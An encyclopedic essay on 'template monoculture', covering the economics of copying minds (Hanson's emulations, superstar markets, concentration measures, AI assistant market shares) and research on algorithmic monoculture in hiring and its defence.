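# Template monoculture: when a few minds are copied billions of times

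## What a template is and how the worry arose

A template monoculture is a population of minds in which most are copies of very few originals. The idea comes from a small literature, mostly by economists and philosophers, on what would happen if people could copy a mind the way they now copy a computer program. An employer who could do this would have little reason to hire a thousand people of ordinary ability, because a thousand copies of one outstanding worker would do the job better. If most employers reasoned this way, a workforce of billions might descend from a few dozen people and share their talents, tastes and blind spots.

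A *template* is the stored state of a mind from which someone makes working copies. A *copy* is one running mind started from a template, identical at first and then shaped by its own experience. An *emulation* is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. The economist Hanson called it an "upload" in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and an "em" in later work. A *clan* is all the copies that descend from one original mind. A clan can have more than one template. If an owner saves a lawyer's emulation, retrains one copy as an accountant and saves the result, there are two templates but one clan.

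In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) used "template" in nearly this sense. He imagined an employer who puts thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of training, builds the template for the next "generation" from the best performers, and deletes the rest. Every copy would start with the saved mind's motives, loyalties and dispositions as well as its skills.

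### How a mind could become copyable

One way to create a template is to start from a living brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to reproduce what the original does, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that cause it, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. An employer who copied a model trained on a lawyer's diary would therefore get the lawyer's writing style but not the lawyer's judgement.

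To make an emulation, researchers would record a living brain's activity to learn how its cells behave. After the subject died, they would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices under an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. Finally, they would build a computer model from the map and tune it until it reproduced the recorded activity.

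So far this works only in part, and only for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found in their survey that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

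Even a complete map of a brain leaves a good deal out. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia with Google and other partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within two weeks hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess these or fit them. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had overtrained it on a single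 track, and it could not play others. A human template obtained by scanning is therefore still hypothetical, and every argument about a market in such templates depends on one becoming possible.

Developers can already make a template without copying a particular person. They train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and store the weights in a file. That file is the template, and an engineer can make a copy just by loading it on another machine.

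### One lawyer, many times over

Writing about the human case, Hanson supposed that researchers would learn to model the small parts of a brain before anyone could write intelligent software from scratch. He compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, already an upload, who is indifferent to having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while she kept her job, her spouse and her painting. Hanson reasons that she might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, and it could be if a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. When wages are well above that minimum, she doesn't need a sponsor, because the copy can borrow the money for its brain and body and still find life worth living while it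 repays the loan. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and the copying continues until the wage falls close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

Hanson's argument applies ordinary labour economics to workers who can be copied. Today, a person willing to work for very little can fill only one job, so she hardly affects the wage. With copying, she could fill every job. The argument therefore doesn't depend on most uploads accepting such low wages. It requires only a few who do, though Hanson adds in a note that there must be enough of them that they cannot band together to keep their wages up.

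Hanson immediately qualified the story in two ways. A large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which might put it at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity. But in many trades, including contract law, a large number of standardized workers might have a special advantage, especially in building a reputation, because a client who has dealt with one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next. Hanson did not estimate how much of the economy belongs to each group of trades, though the answer matters a good deal.

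The lawyer's story alone implies one dominant clan in each trade, so an economy with thousands of trades might still have thousands of templates. But Hanson expected lenders to finance copies to learn trades that no upload yet knew, so a successful clan could spread from one occupation to the next. And if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if computers were so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast, those uploads would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record by the time rivals arrived. Billions of copies of the "first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job.

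That much-repeated phrase is therefore conditional, and it comes from a passage about fairness to latecomers, not sameness. Hanson thought that delaying scanning would worsen the inequality, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and he saw this as a reason to hurry. If scanning became cheap instead, newcomers could keep challenging the incumbents, and the number of surviving templates would depend on how far the best workers outdo the rest.

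In remarks that Gizmodo carried years later, Hanson spoke of training one good lawyer and making a billion copies, with the first drawn from the very best-suited humans. A critic at Econlib (2016) objected that employers would instead choose the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that much of Hanson's detailed picture of the future would then turn out roughly backwards. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise a similar fear in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where they suggest that market demand for compliance could lead one unusually compliant individual to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Hanson's own essay had predicted something similar, that the values of the uploads willing to work for the lowest wages would soon dominate. These writers disagree about the character of the templates but agree that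 there would be few of them, a conclusion that rests on economic reasoning alone.

### What today's AI models share with the lawyer

Copies of a present-day model start out identical, and in this respect they fit the definition of a copy more exactly than emulations are ever likely to. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in a 2024 comment quoted by Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file and that the file never changes after launch.

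It is less clear what counts as one mind. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a scene with seventeen running instances of Claude and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider whether the mind is the model itself, a piece of hardware that runs it, or the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Hardware is an awkward choice because one chip may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between data centres. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, even where several models take turns in it. An assessor of monoculture can leave this dispute open, because seventeen instances of one file have one template whether they are one mind or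 seventeen.

The larger difference from Hanson's lawyer is in learning. A faithful emulation would keep changing as a brain does, so a copy who spent ten years on shipping contracts would become a different lawyer from one who spent them on film rights. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. An instance builds up a rich internal record of its conversation. In Llama 3 70B, by Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. But that record belongs to one conversation, and the next instance starts again from the file, so the population keeps returning to its template. This is closer to another of Shulman's schemes, in which an employer saves an emulation at its peak, starts a fresh copy for each short task and deletes it afterwards.

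Context changes a model's behaviour much more than it would change a person's. The same weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations, and developers use this when they write instructions that give a model a particular persona. Counting weight files may therefore overstate how uniform the behaviour is. Models with the same weights may still make the same mistakes, and testing this requires measuring error correlation, which is how much more often two minds fail on the same cases than they would if their failures were independent.

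### Variety, balance and disparity

A uniform population is one with little diversity. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared what ecologists, economists, energy planners and others mean by diversity and found the same three properties in their definitions. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the members are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Diversity depends on all three. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, and an energy supply that gets 90% from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one split evenly among three more similar sources.

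*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) starts from the same definition but also discusses rival ones under which perfect evenness lowers diversity, because equal numbers are a kind of sameness. Stirling's definition is more useful for a copied workforce, since the worry is that a single template will crowd out the others.

Variety and balance fit into one figure, the effective number of templates. Write each template's share of the population as a fraction *p*, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the total:

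N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose three templates hold 30% of all copies each, and a hundred others hold 0.1% each. To measure the population's diversity, square each template's share and add the squares. The three large templates contribute 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 to the sum, and the hundred small ones contribute 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. One divided by 0.2701 is about 3.7, so although there are 103 templates, the population is only as diverse as one split evenly among fewer than four. The sum is also the chance that two copies picked at random share a template, which here is about 27%. Economists call the same sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and American regulators use it to judge whether a few firms hold too much of a market.

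Other formulas give different results. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, prefers an effective number based on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that gives rare kinds more weight than squaring the shares does. For the same 103 templates, it comes to about 5.9. Squaring is better suited to a question about concentration because the largest groups dominate the result. An assessor must also choose whether to calculate shares from the number of copies, the number of conversations or the amount of work done, since each can give a different answer.

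None of these figures accounts for disparity, because they treat any two templates as wholly different. This can be badly misleading. Suppose the three big templates above were one person saved in three successive years, and each small template came from a different person. The effective number of templates would still be 3.7, but counting by clan would merge the three into a block of 90% and reduce the effective number to 1.2.

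One common remedy weights each pair of kinds by how much they differ. Van Dam objects that this hides *how* the kinds are alike, and gives the example of three industries that each employ three occupations. In one case, all three industries share one occupation. In the other, each pair shares a different occupation. The pairwise measure gives 4/15 both times. Van Dam's own measure, which looks at the whole set of features, rates the first case as more diverse, at 2.08 against 1.89. If the industries were templates and the occupations were weaknesses, the weakness shared by all three templates could make all three fail at once, while a weakness shared by a pair could affect only two. The population that scores higher on diversity would be more exposed, so a diversity score cannot replace an estimate of risk.

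### What an assessor has to find out

The questions about such a population have a natural order, because the later ones need answers to the earlier.

1. How many templates would a market keep, and how unequal would the clans be? If their sizes follow a power law, a handful of the largest may hold most of the population.
2. Would employers who each choose sensibly for themselves end up with less variety than would suit them all together?
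3. How alike are the copies in what they do, and above all in what they get wrong?
4. What single flaw or event could make them fail together, and how likely is it? Uniform crops and asexual species offer the longest record of such trouble.
5. What would happen to invention and culture, and would copies grow apart enough on their own to repair the loss?
6. Who owns the templates, and what power does ownership give?
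7. Is variety worth anything in itself, apart from its effects, and does a duplicate mind add as much value as a new one?
8. How much variety is worth keeping, and by what means? It will seldom come free: to diversify on purpose, as Stirling points out, is to choose some options that one would otherwise have ranked lower.

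## Estimating how many templates a market will keep

### Rosen's superstars

A few singers and comedians earn enormous sums while others nearly as good earn little. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen traced this to two conditions, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises. The first is that buyers regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, so three mediocre recitals do not make up for one fine one, however cheap the tickets. The second is that certain technologies let a very few sellers serve an entire market. A recording, for example, lets a soprano reach everyone who owns a player with no more effort than singing to one hall. Where both conditions hold, most buyers go to the best performer, so small differences in talent lead to very large differences in income.

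Most work can't be recorded and sold as copies. A lawyer has to read each client's contract, and a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, so the best run out of hours and the remaining clients go to others, from the second best to the merely competent. Those others have work because the best have limited time, and copying the best removes that limit. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one person.

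Each extra copy needs its own computer, so running one costs a good deal, unlike replaying a recording. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each kind of job would fall to the cost of that hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The last item suggests that each trade would keep at least two templates. If only one template were suitable, its owner could charge employers an extra fee, so employers may benefit from keeping a slightly worse rival in business.

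### What a small advantage is worth

The best template's lead over its rivals depends on how readily employers will swap one template's work for another's. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one supplier's work becomes 1% cheaper relative to a rival's, the ratio of buyers' purchases from that supplier to their purchases from the rival rises by about σ per cent. The simplest model assumes that σ stays constant whatever mix of suppliers buyers use.

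Suppose every copy costs the same to run, and that in an hour a copy of template 1 does *a₁* units of work and a copy of template 2 does *a₂*. The ratio of their revenues is then

R₁ / R₂ = (a₁ / a₂)^(σ − 1)

If template 1 is 5% more productive than its rival, a unit of its work costs employers 1/1.05 times as much, so they buy 1.05^σ times as many units. Because each unit sells at that lower price, template 1's revenue is 1.05^(σ − 1) times its rival's. At an elasticity σ of 5, that is 1.05⁴, or about 1.2 times. At an elasticity of 50, it is 1.05⁴⁹, or about 11 times. Since all copies cost the same and competition keeps pay close to cost, the better template then also has about 11 times as many copies.

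The same formula gives an effective number of templates. In a long line of templates, each 1% less productive than the one before, the most productive template does about 4% of the work at an elasticity of 5, and the effective number is about 50. With the same spread of talent but an elasticity of 50, it does 39% of the work and the effective number is about 4.

Elasticity presumably differs a lot between trades. When customers care only about a result they can check, such as whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, one template's work can replace another's almost perfectly. Templates are less interchangeable in comedy, because people who like one comedian still want to hear others. The formula gives no forecast, since nobody can measure the elasticity between emulations that do not exist, but it does show that a very small lead can be enough for one template to dominate a market.

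### Hanson's tail exponents

Hanson took another approach to estimating the number, using the sizes of existing groups. In many populations, the number of groups above a given size falls off as a power of that size, and the power is called the tail exponent. When the exponent is 2, doubling the size threshold leaves a quarter as many groups above it. When the exponent is 1, half remain. When it is 0.5, about 71% remain, so very large groups are common enough to hold most of the total. In a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson put the exponent at about 2 for species in a genus and individuals in a family, about 1.4 for personal wealth, and about 1 for today's nations, cities and firms.

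The exponent can be lower still within a single line of business. Hanson cited a study of market shares that covered 506 brands in 48 categories of food, sold in one large urban market in the American Southwest, and 665 brands in 43 categories of sporting goods, sold across the United States. In the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate, 83% of the exponents were below 1. Even so, no brand held more than 75% of its category. The data include 1,171 brands in total but leave out any brand with less than 1% of its category. The average category therefore has only about thirteen brands, which give a rough estimate of the shape of the tail.

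Hanson expected a few clans to dominate each occupation. Most of the trillions of emulations would come from "a few hundred well-known clans", though probably no clan would make up more than a third of them. In his later book, he expected the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages.

The effect of the tail exponent α is easy to calculate for a set of 1,000 clans in which the clan of rank *k* has a size proportional to k^(−1/α).

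| Tail exponent | Where Hanson finds something similar | Largest clan's share | Effective number of clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Species in genera, individuals in families | 1.6% | about 510 |
| 1 | Nations, cities, firms | 13% | about 34 |
| 0.5 | Brands within a product category | 61% | about 2.5 |

The number of clans affects diversity much less than the exponent does. With 300 clans instead of 1,000, an exponent of 1 still gives an effective number of 24. We therefore can't tell much about diversity from a forecast of "a few hundred clans" or "a thousand clans" without also knowing how unequal they would be.

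Hanson's guess of a third fits poorly with an exponent of 0.5, at which the largest clan would hold well over half. The largest of 1,000 clans would hold a third if the exponent were about 0.72, and the effective number would then be about 7. Hanson did not derive his figure of a third, but he had a reason to expect the whole workforce to be less concentrated than any one trade. To explain why firms as a whole have an exponent near 1 if brands within a category have one near 0.5, he inferred that category sizes themselves have an exponent near 1, and that firms suffer when they try to handle too many categories.

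Suppose there are 1,000 trades whose sizes follow an exponent of 1, and each trade has its own clans, whose sizes follow an exponent of 0.5. The effective number of clans in the whole workforce is then 34 × 2.5, or about 85. If the same clans hold the same shares in every trade, it is 2.5. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether a clan that excels at one job can be retrained to excel at the rest, which the brand data don't show.

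### Why early templates may stay ahead

The training term in Hanson's wage formula favours owners who already have many copies. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a template for tax law. An owner with a million copies can recover the money at $10 a copy, while a newcomer with a thousand copies needs $10,000 from each. The newcomer's template has to be much better, or the newcomer has to find a lender who believes it soon will be.

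Dwarkesh Patel (2025) predicted in *What fully automated firms will look like* that firms will train AI workers far more deeply than any human employee, though he was only "25% sure" the essay would turn out roughly right. A firm that can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to give each template doctorates in every relevant field and close knowledge of every system the company uses. Once it has one top engineer, another costs pennies. It can also copy a successful team and assign the copies to a thousand different projects. A rival template would then have to match decades of accumulated training as well as the underlying talent.

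Large clans would also have more chances to find their best member. Hanson expects employers to want much more variation among trainees than among workers. They would train many copies in different ways, keep the one that turned out best, and copy it to make the workforce. A small clan could support fewer of these experiments.

A leading template may keep its position against an equally good rival because it is more familiar. Hanson's top clans each go by a single name, such as "John", know one another very well, and discriminate against clans they seldom meet. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) reports that economists disagree about how superstars' success is related to talent. Rosen thought that stars are better, but by much less than their incomes suggest. In Adler's own theory, familiarity matters too, because people enjoy a performer more when they can discuss her with others who know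 her work. One of several equally gifted singers can therefore become the star by luck. An employer who already knows how to work with a John has a similar reason to hire another.

A market may also fail to discover its best candidates. In *Superstars and mediocrities*, Terviö (2009) argues that employers keep too many known but mediocre workers, who crowd out novices with lower expected talent but a greater chance of proving exceptional. The problem is worst where talent is hard to judge in advance and the other costs of production are high. Copying would ease part of the problem because, as the economist Bryan Caplan points out, an employer could run a few dozen copies of a candidate and see what they accomplish. But the candidate must already have a template. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so an unproven person would have to give up their body before an employer could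 test their copies.

Hanson expects the leading clans to increase their share slowly over time, but he gives no rate. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he gives three causes: further tweaks to emulated minds, random drift in how much capital each clan owns, and growing knowledge of which clans are best at which jobs. Because gains and losses compound, drift would make some clans very rich by luck alone over a long period.

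### What keeps other templates in business

Specialised work leaves room for small clans. Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions* quotes a passage from the book in which Hanson reasons that a clan needs enough members to fill its share of every market it serves. A clan with a tenth of the jobs in a market of one billion clerks must have at least 100 million members, so clans in mass markets are large, while small ones more often serve niches. An assessor who counted kinds of job would find many more clans than one who counted copies. Hanson also expects good work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, which gives an employer a reason to hire from several clans even for one project.

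However, specialisation can increase the number of templates without adding a new clan. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm run by a central AI that produces smaller, specialised versions of itself by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. A version for running data centres would have knowledge of every component of the machines. These versions would differ in skill and tacit knowledge but probably share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take little storage. A thousand of them would count as a thousand templates with one ancestor.

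Early leaders would also face replacement. Hanson's emulated minds grow inflexible with experience and have to retire within a few centuries of experienced time. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, but later scans would take younger people who learn better. Competition would remove unproductive workers and firms more quickly than it does now. These pressures threaten incumbents but need not increase the number of templates in use. If every employer drops the old favourite for the same new one, the effective number rises during the changeover and then falls back. A clan with a saved copy of its founder's younger self could even supply its own replacement.

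The remaining force is taste. Customers who like variety will not buy everything from one template, even if they agree it is the best, which means a low elasticity in the formula above. Hanson expects less product variety in an economy of emulations, which would help innovations spread. Caplan expects more, because he thinks the buyers who matter would be extremely rich humans. They disagree here because they expect different customers, and people living near subsistence have little money to spend on novelty. Their disagreement is separate from whether buyers who choose separately would pay for enough variety.

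### The market for AI assistants

Today's AI assistants offer a rough check on these arguments. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market by June 2026, although it still had more than a billion monthly users. Figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), gave ChatGPT 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, with every other company below 5%. These shares give an effective number of about 3.3 assistants.

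The market looks much more concentrated when measured by sessions instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, which makes the effective number about 1.5. The two firms looked at different months and perhaps at different sets of services, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Somebody who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds seventy sessions a week to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's.

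By either measure, ChatGPT's share is above one third, the limit Hanson expected for any clan. Its share of sessions is also above 75%, which no brand of food or sporting goods exceeded in his data. But chatbots are one product category, and his one-third limit was for a whole economy. ChatGPT also had more than half of users until January, so its lead in users shrank noticeably within months.

These figures show the shares of assistants, which are only a stand-in for the number of templates, or weight files, that handle most requests. The true number would be higher if one assistant runs several models with different weights, and could be lower if other companies' products run on the same models under other names. The figures also miss programs that call a model directly, without opening an app or a website.

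### Which personalities would survive selection

Selection would determine the templates' traits as well as their number. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes most emulations as "very able focused workaholics" who love their jobs and are of the calibre of Olympic medalists, billionaires and heads of state. He expects them to be smarter, calmer, more conscientious, more agreeable and more religious than people today, and to get up earlier.

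Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued at Econlib that employers would instead copy the most "robot-like" people, and the two debated this through the summer of 2016. Caplan expected emulations to get little sympathy, because neither most people nor the law would regard them as human. Humans would at first control which brains were copied and the conditions the copies lived in. With no moral or legal barrier, an owner's only selfish reason to avoid slavery would be not knowing how much the workers could do. The owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then demand as much from all the others. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan adds that choosing docile people would be cheaper still, because the owner would spend nothing on frightening them into compliance. The arrangement would last, because docile workers would not organise a rebellion. Caplan concluded that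 a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality.

Hanson answered mainly from what economists know about productive workers. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argued that the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threats of pain do not motivate them. Such threats seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he added that docility would deserve so much weight only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case free workers would be better value. Docility is also poorly suited to work that requires creativity, initiative or persuasion.

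In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson had already answered a related objection from Alexander, who expected employers to use drugs and mental tweaks to strip workers of everything except attention to the task. Hanson pointed out that breaks raise output, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that people who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He added that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long and careful essays, was the kind of person an employer would want to copy "pretty much just as he is".

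Hanson has the better evidence here, but it comes from people who can resign. An owner choosing among minds that cannot leave faces a different calculation, and the few hundred most productive people alive are not a sample of such minds. Hanson's reply is strongest for the first scans. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he observed that if those scans destroy the brain, the people scanned either expect decent treatment or are murdered.

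The elasticity formula suggests why both economists might be right, but about different trades. A 5% advantage has the same effect on revenue whether it comes from better work or cheaper supervision. Docile templates would therefore win only in trades where employers save more from obedience than they would earn from initiative. Neither economist has estimated how much of the economy those trades make up.

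In either case, acceptance of a very short life would spread. In Hanson's scenario, copies that exist for a few hours and then end do much of the work. Alexander notes that the emulations who do not mind this will volunteer, and the others will fall behind economically. A thousand clans with quite different abilities could therefore share one unusual attitude to death, which the effective number of clans would not measure.

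## Why separate buyers may choose too little variety

An employer who picks the best template for its own work has no reason to care how many other employers have picked the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that such choices can leave every employer worse off, even when the option they all choose is the most accurate. In their model the loss occurs in ordinary conditions, whereas earlier warnings about monoculture mostly concerned shocks, such as a disease that destroys a uniform crop.

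### Two firms and three candidates

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate would be worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that value directly, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose errors are unrelated to the other recruiter's, or buy a ranking from a software vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but if both firms buy it, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

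Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely, so a higher φ means greater accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.17 for the vendor. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms use:

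| This firm uses | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The vendor | 1.276 | 1.235 |

Each firm does better buying the vendor's ranking, whatever its rival does. So both buy it, and each ends up with 1.235, less than the 1.241 each would have had if the vendor did not exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver.

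The vendor improves the first hire from an average of 1.429 to 1.471. But the firm that hires second must take the second candidate on the same list, who is worth 1.000 on average. A second recruiter judging the remaining candidates independently would have found someone worth 1.054 on average, because that recruiter sometimes picks someone the first ranking put too low. The average loss on the second hire is therefore 0.054, which is more than the 0.042 gained on the first.

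If one firm went back to its recruiter, its own first pick would be worse, but its rival's average hire would rise from 1.235 to 1.276. The two hires together would then be worth 2.505, more than when both firms use the vendor (2.471) or when neither does (2.483). So the best arrangement is for one firm to use the vendor and the other its recruiter, but neither firm wants to be the one that keeps its recruiter.

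### When the result holds and how much is lost

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is some higher vendor accuracy at which both firms buy and both end up worse off than if neither had bought. The theorem needs two conditions. The first, which they call a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is worth more, on average, than the second name. The second, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The theorem also assumes that rankings improve smoothly with accuracy and approach the true order as accuracy increases without limit.

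The proof starts with a vendor exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this vendor would do better with its own recruiter, because of the preference for the first position. As the vendor's accuracy rises, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. If both firms use the vendor at that point, each does only as well as it would with a recruiter against a rival using the vendor. By the preference for weaker competition, this is worse than if both used recruiters. If the vendor is slightly more accurate still, each firm does strictly better by buying, but both remain worse off than with two recruiters. In the three-candidate example, this happens when the vendor's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, both firms do better with the vendor than with two recruiters.

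The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that both hold for three candidates when the errors in the candidates' estimated values follow a normal or Laplace distribution. But they found a case with fifteen candidates and Laplace errors where a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. Under Plackett–Luce, another common model of rankings, sharing makes no difference.

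The known losses are mostly small. The loss is about 0.5% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which has normally distributed errors. With three firms and four candidates, they found that each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when no firm wants to switch rankings, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as in the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. The argument has two cases. If other firms have already taken candidates who make up at least half the value of the best arrangement, the current hires include that half. If not, firms could still get more than half of that value by switching rankings, and since none wants to switch, they must already be getting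 at least as much. The result requires that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put a pair in the right order than the wrong one. Without the requirement on rankings, there is no limit to the loss.

### From rankings to templates

The model applies to templates when copies judge the options. Suppose two drug companies staff their research departments with copies, and only one can patent each compound. If both use the best template, the company that chooses second gets the compound that template ranks second. If one company used a slightly weaker template with different blind spots, the two might find a better pair of compounds.

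A market in templates could easily suffer this loss, because the loss in the theorem occurs when the lead is small, and a small lead can be enough to dominate the market. A template far ahead of its rivals would raise the total even if everybody used it.

The comparison is weak in several places. The loss arises only because the firms compete for the same candidates. A copy that drafts a lease for one client takes nothing from another, so the loss doesn't arise in most of a contract lawyer's work. The recruiters' errors are also unrelated, whereas rival templates may make similar errors because they attended the same universities or learned from the same texts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a small qualified group missing from a shared set of training data, which can lead every model trained on it to reject the same people. A buyer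 might therefore gain less by switching templates than a firm would by switching recruiters. Finally, copies with different experience would not produce identical lists, so sharing a template should do less harm than sharing a ranking.

Price, which the model leaves out, works in the opposite direction. Training costs less per copy for a popular template, so employers might choose one even if it were no more accurate than the alternatives. The market would then have less variety than the model predicts.

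### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later defended monoculture against most criticisms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They begin with systemic exclusion, the worry that an applicant whom one algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Someone whom the shared algorithm ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one.

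A shared algorithm might exclude a whole social group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against that group than ninety separate ones are to all be biased against it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out without ranking low on any list. If every firm ranks a candidate second but each has a different favourite, she gets no job. Which system is more likely to shut out a group depends on how the algorithms err. If every available algorithm puts some group or other at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, whereas separate algorithms may not exclude any. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group is excluded, but separate algorithms could still exclude one by accident.

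Variety also doesn't guarantee that different people miss out over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B without a job. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

This defence is convincing for jobs, loans and university places, where what one person is refused goes to somebody else. It is weaker where the number of winners can vary. In Hedden and Raghavan's example, one actor could win every film award if all the juries used the same ranking.

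They find that concerns about agency apply to both separate algorithms and a single shared one. Separate algorithms let a rejected applicant try again elsewhere, but this mostly helps people who can afford to make many applications. A single algorithm gives everyone the same test to game. But with many algorithms, an applicant may do better by gaming one firm's test than by becoming a better worker, because real improvement raises each score only modestly.

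Hedden and Raghavan take the informational objection more seriously. In one set of simulations, firms chose from 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of their quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection may be the one about exploration. Suppose many people are choosing between two options, and each takes whichever has the better record so far. If they all see the same record, an early run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group will probably stay with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. Firms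 that compete for workers have to explore somewhat more, since they can't all hire the same person, but firms with separate records still did better in a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds.

Their main reply is that a monoculture could pool the separate judgements. When every firm used the average of all the firms' estimates, the hires were better than when every firm used the same single estimate or each used its own. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every manager's opinion first. With a copied workforce, an employer who wanted to average the judgements of ten templates would also have to keep all ten running. The reply therefore supports using a common procedure, but not relying on one template.

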